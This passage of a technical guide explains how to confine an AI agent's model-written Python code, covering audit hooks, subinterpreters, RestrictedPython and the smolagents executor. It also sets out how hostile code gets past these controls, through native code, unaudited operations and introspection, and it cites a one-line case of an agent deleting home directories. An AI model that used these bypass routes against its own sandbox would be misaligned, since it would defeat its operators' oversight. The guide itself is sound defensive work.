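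Coghlan suggested embedding a smaller interpreter in CPython, much as other applications embed Lua or JavaScript. He thought MicroPython, a compact version of Python, might work. Others recommended a WebAssembly build of CPython. In 2013 Coghlan had said that even Lua, which is designed for embedding and has a much smaller attack surface than CPython, is hard to secure inside another process. He had also said that restricting such a language enough to make untrusted code harmless often leaves the code unable to do anything useful. Stinner had run into the same problem with pysandbox.

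Another participant in the forum thread explained why CPython is unlikely to change. Python's designers trust programmers to behave reasonably and do not protect them from the consequences of their own actions, a principle known as "consenting adults". JavaScript, by contrast, had to run strangers' code from the start.

The sceptic had suggested that Python's mapping proxy, a read-only view of a dictionary, could be a building block, and had called a known way around it an obvious error. The participant replied by quoting van Rossum's explanation that the proxy exists to prevent accidental changes and was never meant to provide "absolute safety". The participant conceded that a Python secure in the sceptic's sense might be possible, but said it would take a massive rewrite and might no longer be recognizable as Python.

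The failures so far do not prove that hiding Python's dangerous functions can never confine code. But an application that has to run untrusted code today has only the existing CPython, whose developers close reports that code can escape from emptied builtins as "not a bug". Anyone who builds a sandbox on it has to find and block each new escape route without their help, in every release.

### Features that look like isolation

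Several Python features have names or descriptions that suggest confinement. One is the virtual environment, a directory with its own installed packages, which lets two projects on one machine use different versions of the same library. It affects where `import` looks for packages, but code running in it can still read the user's files, open connections and inherit the application's environment variables, including the password.

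Isolated mode, which the option `-I` turns on, also affects where Python looks for modules. According to the Python documentation's *Command line and environment* page, Python then searches neither the script's own directory nor the user's personal package directory, and it ignores environment variables whose names begin with `PYTHON`. For the sales job, this prevents a stray `csv.py` next to the script from replacing the real `csv` module. But the sales job needs its surroundings protected from the script, and isolated mode does not do that. The script can still read the database password, because the option only makes Python ignore its own environment variables and does not delete any.

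Subinterpreters come closer to a real boundary. A subinterpreter is a second Python interpreter in the same process, with its own imported modules and its own builtins. The feature has existed since Python 2.2, but until recently only C code could use it. The separation was also relatively incomplete before version 3.12. Python 3.14 added a standard library module for subinterpreters, so an application can now create one and run source code in it with two lines of Python.

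In a 2013 message quoted by Coghlan, Heimes wondered whether subinterpreters with fewer builtins could provide isolation. The forum thread began with a similar hope, and Coghlan replied that each subinterpreter contains the full power of the Python runtime, so it is just as hard to sandbox as the main one. According to the Python documentation for *concurrent.interpreters*, interpreters in one process can never be strictly isolated because they share its memory, and developers should not use them in security-sensitive situations where interpreters shouldn't have access to each other's data. If the sales job ran in a subinterpreter, it would not see the application's Python variables by default, but it could import the usual module and read the password from the environment, which belongs to the whole process.

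`ast.literal_eval` accepts only text that describes plain data, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, and turns it into Python objects. It does not look up names or call functions, so it cannot run programs and would reject the sales job. An application could use it to read a result that the job returned as text.

Python's manual once called `literal_eval` safe but later dropped the word as misleading. A fairly small input can exhaust memory or processor time, and Cannon added a warning that a sufficiently large or complex string can crash the interpreter. If the sales job's code were hostile, it could return such a string as its answer. An application that expects one number can check the text's length and then pass the text to `float` instead.

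## How do Python's audit hooks work?

Just before CPython performs certain operations, it raises an audit event, which has a name and some arguments, and passes it to every audit hook. It does this however the code reached the operation, so a hook can catch code that can't call `open` by name but reaches the C function behind it another way.

Python's developers added audit hooks in version 3.8, mainly so that administrators could monitor Python programs. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the feature's design document, describes two weaknesses of monitoring programs from outside. One is a lack of context. A tool that watches the operating system may report that something started listening on port 5678, but not which process did, what command started that process or what the program was doing at the time. If the sales job ran inside the application, such a tool might record a new connection without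 showing whether the application was querying its database or the model's code was sending the sales figures somewhere.

The other weakness is that Python can do a job without the tool administrators expect. They may log every use of `curl`, a common command for downloading files, but Python's `urlretrieve` function makes the same kind of request without it.

Audit hooks can stop an operation as well as record it, so they can provide some prevention. The sales job needs prevention as well as detection, because a log entry about a stolen password comes too late to protect the password. For an administrator, detecting an intruder may matter much more than stopping one early. Dower argued for this priority on the grounds that a barrier generally drives attackers to routes that are harder to detect.

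### One event from start to finish

When the sales job calls `open("sales.csv", newline="")`, CPython goes through these steps:

1. Its C code works out the path, the mode (`"r"` for reading) and a number that encodes options for the kernel.
2. Before making the system call that opens the file, it raises an event named `open` with those three values as arguments.
3. It calls the hooks one at a time, in the order in which the program added them. Each hook receives the event's name and a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) containing the arguments.
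4. If every hook returns normally, CPython asks the kernel to open the file.

A hook can block the operation by raising an exception. CPython then skips the remaining hooks and does not call the kernel to open the file, and the exception is raised in the sales job at the line that called `open`. A hook can also end the whole process. The official Python documentation for `sys` advises programs not to handle exceptions from hooks and to stop as quickly as possible when one occurs.

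CPython ignores whatever a Python hook returns, so a hook can't change an operation, for example by substituting a different file. Because the event comes before the operation, a log of events records attempts. If `sales.csv` doesn't exist, the log will contain the same `open` entry as if it did. Once the file is open, reading its rows raises no further events.

Dower recommended raising each event at the lowest possible level, so that different Python functions that end in the same operation all trigger it. CPython's tests check this for files. They install a hook that refuses `open` events and check that several file-opening functions all fail, including one that loads encryption settings and others that read or write command history. Such a hook would also catch the kind of error-message flaw that pysandbox had, because current CPython raises an `open` event when it opens a file to quote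 it in an error message.

### Adding hooks

A Python program adds a hook by calling `sys.addaudithook`, but Python has no function for removing or replacing one. CPython's tests simulate temporary hooks with a switch that makes a hook ignore all later events, although CPython still calls it.

Because an audit hook cannot be removed, a strict one belongs in a separate process that runs one job and then ends. If an application added the hook to its own process before running the sales job, the hook would still block the application's own database connections after the job finished.

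Programs written in C can add hooks with `PySys_AddAuditHook`, even before the interpreter starts. These hooks apply to every interpreter in the process and run before any hooks added from Python. A hook added from Python applies only to the interpreter that added it, so it receives no events from a subinterpreter.

A hook added from Python can also miss code that runs during start-up. Installed packages can include `.pth` files, which add folders to Python's search path and can execute code before the application's first line. Only a hook added from C before that code runs receives its events. Python 3.15 introduces `.start` files, which name the function to call at start-up. The release notes, dated 9 October 2026, describe them as a step towards making start-up code easier to audit.

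Adding a hook raises an event, `sys.addaudithook`, which lets existing hooks block the addition. If one of them raises a `RuntimeError`, Python leaves out the new hook without reporting an error. On a company machine where an administrator has already installed hooks, a developer could therefore wrongly assume that an application's own hook is active. The program can check by raising its own event with `sys.audit` and seeing whether the new hook received it, as CPython's tests do.

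Programs have no direct way to detect other hooks. Dower rejected a proposal for a flag that would reveal them, because he knew of no legitimate reason for a program to behave differently under auditing. He also rejected putting the audit functions in a separate small module instead of `sys`, because an attacker could easily replace that module with one that did nothing. A working replacement for `sys`, which almost every program needs, would be much harder to make.

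The events add little overhead when no hook is installed. Dower ran Python's standard benchmarks with the events in place but no hook, and the vast majority ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower. Since raising an event can't speed a program up, much of that spread is probably measurement noise. The figures cover the events in the original design, and CPython has added more since.

Dower did not consider how much a hook slows a program, because developers who add one have chosen to trade speed for information. The slowdown depends on how many events the program raises and what the hook does with them. For the sales job it should be small even with a million rows, because neither reading a row nor adding a number raises an event.

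### Which operations raise events

Python's *Audit events table* lists well over a hundred events. The following are the most relevant to running an agent's code:

| Operation | Event | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | `open` | path, mode, flags |
| List a folder | `os.listdir` | path |
| Delete a file | `os.remove` | path, dir_fd |
| Import a module | `import` | module, filename, sys.path, sys.meta_path, sys.path_hooks |
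| Compile source text | `compile` | source, filename |
| Run compiled Python code with `exec` or `eval` | `exec` | code_object |
| Look up a network address | `socket.getaddrinfo` | host, port, family, type, protocol |
| Create a socket | `socket.__new__` | self, family, type, protocol |
| Connect to another machine | `socket.connect` | self, address |
| Start a program | `subprocess.Popen` | executable, args, cwd, env |
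| Run a shell command | `os.system` | command |
| Load a native library through `ctypes` | `ctypes.dlopen` | name |
| Call a C function through `ctypes` | `ctypes.call_function` | func_pointer, arguments |
| Look up a class or function while loading a pickle | `pickle.find_class` | module, name |

A pickle is a Python object saved as bytes, and loading one can run code. In CPython's tests, a hook that blocks the `pickle.find_class` event stops a pickle that would have called a function, but still allows one that contains only numbers and strings.

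One action often raises several events. A download with Python's `urllib` raises `urllib.Request` with the full address, then `http.client.connect` with the host and port, and then the `socket` events. The later events roughly match what is visible at the operating system level, and the earlier ones add the context that Dower found missing. Other code can raise events too. For example, the application's database module could call `sys.audit` with a name such as `salesapp.query` before each query.

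The tables of events in *PEP 578* are only suggestions, so developers writing a hook need the event names from the documentation for their version of Python. *PEP 578* lists the event for opening a file as `io.open`, but in CPython it is `open`. A hook that tested for `io.open` would never block a file, and nothing would reveal the mistake. *PEP 578* also suggests an event for a change to any attribute of a class, but CPython's tests check that replacing a class's method raises none.

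Each event name has a fixed list of arguments. Python's developers treat this list as a public interface and may change it only between feature releases, such as from 3.14 to 3.15. Other implementations of Python can use different names and arguments. They must provide `sys.audit`, but it may do nothing.

Developers have added audit events as they have found gaps. Python 3.14 added `_posixsubprocess.fork_exec`, which CPython raises in an internal function for starting programs. CPython's test for this event starts a program through `multiprocessing` instead of `subprocess`. The same change made the `readline` module's functions for reading and writing command history files raise `open`.

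*gh-138310* (Roach, 2025) closed a similar gap while Python 3.15 was in development. `importlib.import_module`, which can import a module whose name is computed at runtime, now raises an `import` event, as the `import` statement does. On versions without the change, a hook that watches only for `import` events can miss modules loaded this way.

The 3.15 release notes describe no new audit events, but they do describe a feature that affects when an event occurs. For example, `lazy import json` postpones loading the module until the program first uses it. In *Concerns about `-X lazy_imports=none`*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant proposed a short hook for pip, Python's package installer. After a certain point, the hook would have refused all imports except those of modules compiled into the interpreter, and the participant expected it to catch lazy imports as well.

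### The separate hook for code files

Operating systems can restrict which programs run, for example by checking a file's permissions or comparing its contents with an approved fingerprint. These checks don't apply to a Python source file because the kernel treats it as ordinary data that the interpreter reads. *PEP 578* therefore added a second hook, which handles files that Python opens to run.

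When Python imports a module from a file or runs a script, it opens the file with `io.open_code`. By default, this function opens the file for reading. A C program can install a handler that receives the file's full path and returns an object that Python reads the code from. The handler can refuse the file by raising an exception. It can also read the whole file into memory, check it and return that copy, so that Python runs the same bytes the handler checked.

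A process can have only one such handler, and any attempt to set a second fails. Python code has no function for setting one. This makes the handler harder to tamper with than an ordinary hook, but a developer has to write it in C.

The `io.open_code` handler does not cover code that arrives as text, because `compile`, `exec` and `eval` bypass `io.open_code`. An agent's application typically uses one of these three to run what the model wrote. A handler could ensure that `import csv` loads an approved copy of the `csv` module, but it would never receive the sales job. Only the `compile` event gives a hook access to that source text. The handler also does not cover data files such as pickles, even though loading a pickle can run code.

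Dower wrote that developers should treat it as a bug if CPython or its standard library opens code with the wrong function and so bypasses the handler. In a case from March 2026, according to Python's security announcement, the part of CPython that loads old-style `.pyc` files (compiled Python code) did not use `io.open_code`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2297* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.7 out of 10. Python's developers published it as a vulnerability, whereas they do not treat escapes from emptied builtins as bugs. Someone who relies on the code-opening hook can therefore expect fixes for gaps like this one.

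### A hook for the sales job

The following program runs the sales job under a hook. The application starts it as a separate process and sends it the model's code as input.

```python
import csv
import os
import sys

FOLDER = os.path.realpath("/srv/sales-job")   # contains only sales.csv
os.chdir(FOLDER)
generated_code = sys.stdin.read()

PROGRAMS = ("subprocess.", "_posixsubprocess.", "os.system", "os.exec",
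            "os.fork", "os.posix_spawn", "os.spawn", "pty.spawn")

def guard(event, args):
    print(event, args, file=sys.stderr)
    if event == "open":
        path = args[0]
        if isinstance(path, int):
            raise RuntimeError("refused: file given by number")
        if os.path.dirname(os.path.realpath(os.fsdecode(path))) != FOLDER:
            raise RuntimeError(f"refused: {path} is outside the job's folder")
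    elif event.startswith("socket.") or event.startswith(PROGRAMS):
        raise RuntimeError(f"refused: {event}")

sys.addaudithook(guard)
exec(generated_code, {"__name__": "__main__"})
```

The hook logs every event and stops the code from opening files outside one folder, using the network or starting programs. It has to convert each path to a full path because the event contains the path as the code gave it, which may be relative to the current folder. The path can also be an integer, the kernel's number for a file that is already open. The sales job doesn't need to open files by number, so the hook refuses integers.

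The hook writes its log to a stream that is already open. If it opened a log file each time, that would raise another `open` event and call the hook again, repeating until Python reached its recursion limit.

While the correct sales job runs on Linux, the log should contain three entries, shortened here:

```text
compile (b'import csv\n\nwith open("sales.csv"...', '<string>')
exec (<code object <module> ...>,)
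open ('sales.csv', 'r', 524288)
```

There is no entry for `import csv` because the program imported `csv` before it added the hook, and importing a module that Python has already loaded raises no event. Without that first import, Python would have had to open its library's `csv.py` or a compiled copy, both of which are outside the folder, so the hook would have stopped a correct job.

If the model mistakenly writes `open("/data/sales.csv")`, the log records the wrong path and the hook raises an error before Python makes the system call to open the file. The agent receives the error message and can correct the path. If the model tries to count the rows with `os.system("wc -l sales.csv")`, the log records the command and the hook blocks it before any program starts. The hook blocks new programs because the job could otherwise start another Python interpreter, which would run without the hook.

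The hook also refuses some harmless code. A model's script might import Python's `decimal` module to add up money exactly. The log would contain an `import` event for `decimal`, then an `open` event for a library file, and the job would stop there. A script that imported `urllib.request` to fetch exchange rates would normally fail the same way, before it raised any `socket` event. The developer could import `decimal` in advance or allow reads from Python's library folder.

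The type of exception matters too, because a lot of Python code treats an `OSError`, the usual error for missing or unreadable files, as something to recover from. If the hook raised one when Python tried to read a compiled copy of a module, the import system would try the source file next. A `RuntimeError` is less likely to trigger this kind of recovery, but a script can still catch it. Model-written code might contain a general error handler that sets the total to 0. The hook would then block the wrong path, but the agent would receive 0 as a plausible answer. Ending the process from inside the hook avoids this, although the application then has to get the explanation from the log.

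### Operations that the hook lets through

The hook checks a file's path but not its mode, so a script that opened `sales.csv` for writing by mistake could erase its contents. Deletion is worse because the hook only logs it, even outside the folder, so `os.remove` can delete any file that the user's account has rights to delete. A mistake like the one that made Codex delete users' home directories could still do damage.

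A better rule for such a small job is to refuse every event except those it needs. The correct script raises only `compile`, `exec` and `open`, so the hook could allow those three, check that `open` uses mode `"r"`, and refuse all others. It would also have to allow `sys.excepthook`, which Python raises before it reports an uncaught error. The hook would then refuse deletion and any events that a later version of Python adds.

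A hook can refuse only operations that raise events, and reading an environment variable does not appear to raise one. Python's table of audit events lists `os.putenv` for setting a variable and `os.unsetenv` for deleting one, but no event for reading. This fits how CPython works, since it copies the variables into a Python object, `os.environ`, when it starts, and looking up an entry there is an ordinary operation in the process's own memory.

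A script that printed all its environment variables to find out why a path was wrong would therefore also print the password, unless the application had started the process without it. The agent would pass that output to the model, and the log would contain no entry for this.

An endless loop raises no events either, nor does a list that grows until memory runs out. Python raises a `time.sleep` event when a script pauses, so the stricter hook would stop a script that tried to sleep for an hour, but not one that spent the hour calculating, because CPython would not call the hook. Something else therefore has to enforce the limits of 256 MB and 5 seconds, even for scripts that are buggy rather than malicious. Python's documentation also warns that hooks are unsuitable for building a sandbox, because malicious code can disable or bypass those added from Python.

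## Can audit hooks confine hostile code?

An audit hook added from Python cannot confine hostile code. Python's documentation for `sys.addaudithook` says that hooks are "not suitable for implementing a 'sandbox'" and that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" any hook added with that function. The documentation source for Python 3.15 has the same wording.

The `guard` function written for the sales job is a hook of this kind, so it can catch mistakes but can't reliably stop an attack.

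### Why hostile code can get past a hook

A hook added from Python is an ordinary function in the same memory as the code it checks. It makes decisions using other Python objects, such as modules and stored settings, and CPython doesn't isolate those objects from code that an application passes to `exec`. Python has no function for removing a hook, but this doesn't protect the memory that holds it. The hook is therefore at level 1, cooperative, on georgebuilds' scale of sandbox strength.

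Native code can make a system call without reaching any of the points where CPython raises events. Loading a library through `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call C functions, raises an event, but only some ways of calling the library's functions do. When a call does raise an event, the event contains only the function's address and arguments, and a hook can hardly determine from those what the function will do.

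Pure Python code can also do things that raise no event, such as reading the password from the environment. Dower let each implementation of Python choose its events, partly so that it could leave out those that are noisy or slow the program down. For instance, CPython raises the `exec` event for an explicit request to run compiled code, but not each time one function calls another. Heimes (2021) adds that hooks may not run very late in the interpreter's shutdown.

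Other gaps are mistakes. *SourcelessFileLoader does not use io.open_code()* (Larson, 2026) describes a flaw in the loading of old `.pyc` files that let code bypass the code-opening hook. According to Ubuntu's notes, the flaw dates back to Python 3.8, the first version with hooks, so it had been in CPython for more than six years when it was announced.

Victor Stinner, who wrote pysandbox, called audit events "a whack a mole game" (vstinner, 2021). He argued that they amount to a deny list, so a single forgotten event may be enough for an attacker to take control of the application.

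The stricter rule suggested for the sales job is an allow list that refuses every event except the few the job needs, so the developer no longer has to remember to block `os.remove`. But a hook can refuse only the events it receives, so any operation that CPython does not audit still goes through. Stinner's objection to deny lists still applies, because the set of audited operations is itself a deny list, and the developer writing the hook can't complete it.

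Another reason, which Dower gives in PEP 578, is that Python itself needs some of the abilities a sandbox would have to deny. Python can't import modules from source without the ability to compile text into bytecode, but if a sandbox leaves that ability in place, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower knew of no feasible general way to decide whether an operation is safe. A hook for the sales job has this problem with `open`, because the event for a library file can look the same whether the import system or the model's code requested it.

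### The contest of 2021

In a capture-the-flag contest, players try to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. One such contest, AntCTF x D^3CTF, included a challenge built with audit hooks. The Python Security Response Team, which handles vulnerabilities in CPython, received several reports from it.

Stinner told the other developers about the reports on 8 March 2021 and attributed them to a misunderstanding of what hooks were for. He thought it perfectly fine that attackers could exploit missing events, as long as the manual explained this. He wrote that the manual should at least state explicitly that nobody should build a sandbox with hooks. Later that day, in *sys.addaudithook() documentation should be more explicit on its limitations*, Stinner (2021) pointed to a second recent contest that had used hooks.

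The warning was already in design documents, but few users of the function would have opened them. Dower (2017) told administrators in *PEP 551* not to try to build a sandbox within the Python runtime, and PEP 578 has a section called "Why Not A Sandbox".

The question also came up in March 2019, before Python adopted hooks, when Ivan Pozdeev asked for a threat model, a statement of which uses the hooks should protect and from what. He argued that without one, nobody could judge whether hooks were an effective security measure. Dower replied that PEP 578 covered only the new functions, and that users had to design their own threat models because they were too diverse for Python's developers to predict their needs. This was reasonable for such a general feature, but it meant the manual didn't cover what hooks could not stop.

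Dower eventually wrote the missing paragraph himself. Dower (2022), in *gh-87604*, added the present warning on 11 November 2022, twenty months after Stinner's message.

### The best case for hooks

In PEP 578, Dower acknowledges that hooks make "some level of sandboxing" possible because they can "safely prevent an operation occurring", although he expected most people to use them for logging. The PEP is less categorical than Stinner, who wrote that it explicitly excludes building a sandbox with hooks.

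Audit hooks have an advantage over pysandbox, which had to block every path to the function for opening files. A hook can leave that function accessible and block the attempt to open a file.

For a security-sensitive hook, the documentation requires at minimum that developers add it through the C function `PySys_AddAuditHook` before the interpreter starts, and that they remove or closely monitor modules that allow arbitrary changes to memory, such as `ctypes`.

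In a 2021 reply to vstinner, Dower said he regarded hooks added after start-up, including all those added from Python, as tools for logging and debugging, so bypassing one is not a security issue. He said no one should be able to bypass a hook added before start-up unless earlier events have indicated that a bypass is coming, and he wanted any exception reported as a security issue. CPython's developers never made such a commitment to pysandbox users.

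However, Dower's commitment does little for an application that runs an agent's code. He noted that the hooks should already have collected all the code that Python compiled, imported or executed, so a bypass would have to happen "without arbitrary code execution". The sales job starts with arbitrary code execution, because the application passes the model's program to `exec`. The `compile` event then gives the hook the whole source text before the program runs. If the program later got around the hook, that event would arguably count as the advance indication, even if no person or program had recognized the danger, so Python's developers might not treat the bypass as a security issue.

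Python's *Security policy* supports the same conclusion. It does not count documented behaviour as a vulnerability, and its examples include `exec` running arbitrary code and `ctypes` changing arbitrary memory.

Meeting the documentation's first condition, a hook in C from the start, removes some weaknesses and leaves others:

| Weakness | Hook added from Python | Hook added in C before start-up |
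|---|---|---|
| Untrusted code can use introspection to reach objects that the hook relies on | Yes | No, if the hook relies on no Python objects |
| Some Python code can run before the hook is active | Yes | No |
| Native code can act without raising events | Yes | Yes |
| Some Python operations raise no event | Yes | Yes |
| A memory bug in CPython or an extension module can expose the hook | Yes | Yes |
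| Code can use unlimited memory and processor time | Yes | Yes |

The second condition reduces the native code problem. The documentation names `ctypes` only as an example, so the developer has to examine every module that the job can load. This is manageable for the sales job, which needs only `csv`. An agent that analyses data with NumPy and similar packages loads a large amount of compiled code, and the developer would have to trust all of it.

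Monitoring `ctypes` is weaker than removing it, because a job this small normally finishes well within a second, which leaves little time to react to a log entry.

### Detection before prevention

PEP 551 explains why Dower cared more about recording events than about blocking them. The first version, from August 2017, also contained the design of the hooks. He later moved the design into PEP 578 and kept PEP 551 as advice for administrators. PEP 551 is now marked "Withdrawn", and a note at the top recommends that readers consult their own security experts, so it is useful for understanding Dower's reasoning but is not current official guidance.

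Dower ranked preventing malicious use as valuable, detecting it as important, and detecting attempts to bypass detection as critical. He based this ranking on a common view among security specialists that nobody can prevent every attack and that defenders often discover an attack only after it has succeeded. By then, he wrote, protections such as sandboxing have already failed, and defenders are left to find, track and remove the malicious code.

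He had in mind an attacker who gets into an organization's network and stays there unnoticed. Such an attacker might start on a developer's machine, without administrator rights, and reach the production machines through the normal software release process. Python suits this attacker because it is already installed on many machines and can run code that is never saved to a file.

An agent's code is a different threat because whoever wrote it may need only one run to take whatever is within reach. Prevention therefore has to come first for the sales job, and Dower's ranking applies to what the application should do in case prevention fails.

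PEP 551 illustrates its advice with `spython`, a restricted program that would replace the ordinary `python` command on production machines. Dower linked to an example implementation, but official distributions of Python do not include it. `spython` works as follows:

- It runs only a script file, with no options before the file's name, so a user can't pass it code on the command line or through standard input.
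- Before the interpreter starts, it adds a hook in native code that logs every event and refuses any further hooks.
- When Python loads code from a file, it accepts only names that end in `.py`, which excludes compiled copies.
- It refuses calls to `os.system`, and it stops a pickle from looking up classes and functions in the default way.

These rules would not confine the sales job. `spython` refuses `os.system` but allows `subprocess.Popen`, even when the call starts a shell, which has much the same effect. Dower reasoned that an attacker can more easily trick a running application into calling `os.system`, because it takes a single string, and that production code has little reason to use it but many legitimate uses for `subprocess.Popen`. This makes sense when the application's own code is trustworthy and the attacker controls only some of its input, but an attacker who writes the whole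 program can call `subprocess.Popen` directly.

`spython` would also block `guard`, as it does any hook added from Python. To use both, a developer would have to rewrite the sales job's rules in C and build them into a custom version of `spython`. Dower advised organizations to build their own version and connect it to their existing security systems.

Dower saw two good options for untrusted code. One was to prevent unauthorized code from starting, which an organization can do by signing the programs it has approved. This doesn't suit an agent, because the model writes a new program for each task and nobody has approved it in advance. The other was to run unrestricted Python in an environment with "at least hypervisor-level isolation". A hypervisor runs virtual machines, each with its own kernel. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so it would not meet this standard.

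Dower also warned against relying on static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to verify untrusted code. Searching the model's source code for dangerous function names before running it is a simple form of static analysis.

### Logs from inside a stronger sandbox

Hooks are more useful when something else confines the code. Suppose the application runs the sales job in a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel) that has no network device and doesn't contain the password. A hook inside the microVM can record what the code attempts, and the microVM still limits the damage if the code disables the hook.

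The log should leave the sandbox as quickly as possible. Dower recommended copying logs to a central place rather than keeping them in a local file, which an attacker who controls the machine may delete. `guard` already writes to the standard error stream, which the application can read from outside the sandbox as the job runs. Hostile code in the same process can also write to that stream, so some entries may be fake. But the code can't remove entries that the application has already received.

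`guard` also follows his advice to log an event before refusing it. He warned that developers who don't "will regret not knowing why your process disappeared". When an agent's sales job fails, the log entry shows whether the model mistyped a path or the job tried to reach an outside address.

He advised against filtering events inside the hook, since harmless events can help investigators reconstruct an attack or spot an attempt to avoid the hook. An import from source normally produces an `import` event, a call to open the file and a `compile` event. Attempts to bypass auditing often suppress some of these but not all, so an import with no matching `compile` event may deserve a closer look, although an import from a compiled copy can legitimately skip compilation.

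Dower warns that logs have no value unless somebody reviews them, which is hard when an application runs thousands of jobs. The sales job is fairly easy to review automatically because a correct run produces only three entries. The application can stop the microVM when a fourth appears and keep the log for a person to examine. An agent that installs packages and trains models produces far more events and has no fixed pattern to compare them with, so its log is more likely to help in an investigation afterwards.

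The log can contain sensitive material. The `compile` event includes the program's source text, and `urllib.Request` includes the headers and data of a web request, where programs often put access keys. An application that returns raw log entries to the model could therefore leak a key it had otherwise kept from the model.

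## Do restricted interpreters written in Python do better?

An audit hook can check only the operations for which CPython raises events. A restricted interpreter works from the program's source text, so it can also check attribute lookups and loops, which don't raise events.

RestrictedPython and the `LocalPythonExecutor` in smolagents block far more than an emptied dictionary of builtins does, but researchers have repeatedly found ways out of both. Both are ordinary Python code that runs inside the application's process, and both work on a program's syntax tree, the structure that Python builds when it parses source text. For example, `row["amount"]` becomes a node for looking up an item, which contains nodes for the variable `row` and the text `"amount"`. RestrictedPython, which grew out of the web application server Zope, changes the tree and lets CPython run the result. The smolagents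 executor carries out each node itself.

### How RestrictedPython rewrites a program

An application normally turns source text into bytecode with Python's `compile` and runs it with `exec`. RestrictedPython replaces the first step with `compile_restricted`, which rejects any syntax that its developers haven't allowed. It also rejects names that begin with an underscore, which blocks the most direct ways to escape through introspection.

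It then replaces sensitive operations with calls to guards, which are functions that the application supplies. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) explains, reading an attribute becomes a call to `_getattr_`, looking up an item becomes a call to `_getitem_`, and writing and printing go through `_write_` and `_print_`. Loops go through `_getiter_`. In the sales job, this line adds up the column:

```python
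total = sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f))
```

After the rewriting, it is roughly equivalent to this:

```python
total = sum(float(_getitem_(row, "amount"))
            for row in _getiter_(_getattr_(csv, "DictReader")(f)))
```

The application's `_getattr_` can allow `DictReader` and block everything else in `csv`. Its `_getitem_` receives each row and the column name, so it could block access to a column of customer names. The model's code can't define its own `_getattr_`, because that name begins with an underscore.

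RestrictedPython's developers note that the rewritten program could still call any library, so the application also has to give `exec` a reduced set of builtins and a list of permitted modules. They supply ready-made sets, one of which includes the modules `math`, `random` and `string`. For the sales job, a developer would have to add `csv` and a checked version of `open`, like `import_csv` and `open_sales` in the earlier `exec` example. The rewritten program can still loop forever or fill the memory.

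Unlike restricted execution mode, RestrictedPython blocks new syntax until somebody allows it and has maintainers who review each new version of Python. According to RestrictedPython's *Changes*, they added support for Python 3.9 only after checking the security implications of its new syntax. They were cautious even about the statement `...`, which does nothing. They allowed it in May 2019, withdrew it four months later because its implications were not entirely clear, and allowed it again in May 2026. RestrictedPython supports only CPython, currently versions 3.10 to 3.14, because its developers consider it unsafe on other implementations.

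### How the smolagents executor runs the same line

`LocalPythonExecutor` is a small interpreter written in Python. When it reaches the line that adds up the column, it does the following:

1. It finds an assignment to `total` and starts on the right-hand side.
2. It finds a call and looks up `sum` among the functions it allows.
3. It looks up `csv`, which exists only if the application permitted that import, gets `DictReader` from it and calls `DictReader` with the open file.
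4. For each row, it looks up `"amount"` and passes the text to `float`.
5. It adds up the numbers with `sum` and stores the result as `total` in its own table of variables.

The executor raises an error for any operation that its developers haven't defined. Hugging Face's 2025 post *New smolagents update* describes a further check on the value that each step returns. Numbers, strings and lists pass, but the executor stops if a step returns a dangerous function or module.

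The default import list in version 1.13 included modules such as `math`, `re` and `datetime`, but not `csv`. An application would have to add `csv` and could supply `open_sales` as an additional function.

The executor can also stop an endless loop, which neither emptied builtins nor audit hooks can do. Hugging Face's guide for version 1.13 describes a cap on the total number of elementary operations, and its example shows a `while` loop stopping after a million iterations. The current version also has a default timeout of 30 seconds, which the application could shorten to 5 seconds for the sales job.

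Counting operations is a rough way to limit resources. Each row of the sales file takes several operations, so a correct job could reach the cap on a long enough file. But a single call to a numerical library might count as a few operations and run for minutes. The executor also has no setting to limit memory, so a list that doubles in length thirty times needs few operations but may use up all the memory on the machine.

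### What the projects promise

RestrictedPython's developers describe it as a tool that helps to define a trusted environment and run untrusted code inside it, but state that it is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". This distinction is hard to apply in practice, but it makes the application's developer responsible for the guards, builtins and permitted modules. RestrictedPython's developers also recommend protecting the application and its server by other means.

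Hugging Face now claims less security for its Python executor than it once did. An early version of its guide called the executor "designed for security", but also said that it was not watertight. The guide for smolagents 1.13 presented it as a first layer of security. The current reference, *Python code executors*, describes it as "not a security sandbox" and tells developers to use a remote executor to isolate untrusted code. The links in the text version of that page show that it applies to smolagents 1.26.0.

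A remote executor runs the code outside the application's process, but not necessarily on another machine. The Docker version listens by default on an address that only the developer's machine can reach. Other versions use the cloud services E2B, Modal and Blaxel. *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) also lists Pyodide, a WebAssembly build of CPython. In the simple E2B set-up that Hugging Face describes, the application calls the model locally, sends the agent's state and the generated code to the sandbox, and gets only the output back. It does not transfer secrets. This would keep the sales job's database password out of the generated code's reach, as long as the agent's state did not contain it.

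The sales job is untrusted code, and Hugging Face's 2025 post strongly recommends Docker or E2B over local execution for production agents.

### Why each permitted import adds to what must be trusted

Under restricted execution mode, a module written in Python ran with the same restrictions as the code that imported it. The newer tools restrict only the program they receive. RestrictedPython rewrites that program, and the smolagents executor interprets it. When the program calls `csv.DictReader`, the real `DictReader` runs without guards and with all the application's rights. The developer therefore has to trust everything `DictReader` can do with arguments chosen by the model.

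`csv` is a fairly small module, but Python modules import one another. Hugging Face warns that the seemingly harmless `random` gives access to `os`, which can start other programs. The executor blocks that route, but a developer who permits a large package would have to check the whole package for similar routes.

A permitted module can also do harm while working as intended. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, an image-processing package. A program allowed to import Pillow could fill the disk by saving thousands of images, and the executor would report no error.

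Choco094late (2026) reported in *Submit #752774* that when an operator permits a package such as `requests`, the model's code can reach a company's internal services. GitLab rates this as a medium-severity vulnerability (6.3 out of 10) in all versions up to 1.24.0 and lists no solution. It's debatable whether the executor is at fault, because an operator who permits `requests` has permitted network requests. But an operator who wanted the agent to read public web pages may not have realized that this also gave it access to internal addresses.

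Collective Ambidexterity's *About RestrictedPython*, a guide for developers of the content management system Plone, explains that Plone marks only a few modules as safe to import because nobody can vet the whole of Python's library for safety.

NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents*, by a security consultancy, recommends against extending the import list in smolagents. It advises developers to write narrow tools for anything that involves files, databases or the internet, and to leave only logic, arithmetic and text handling to the model's code. The sales job could use this one:

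```python
def read_column(name):
    with open("sales.csv", newline="") as f:
        return [row[name] for row in csv.DictReader(f)]
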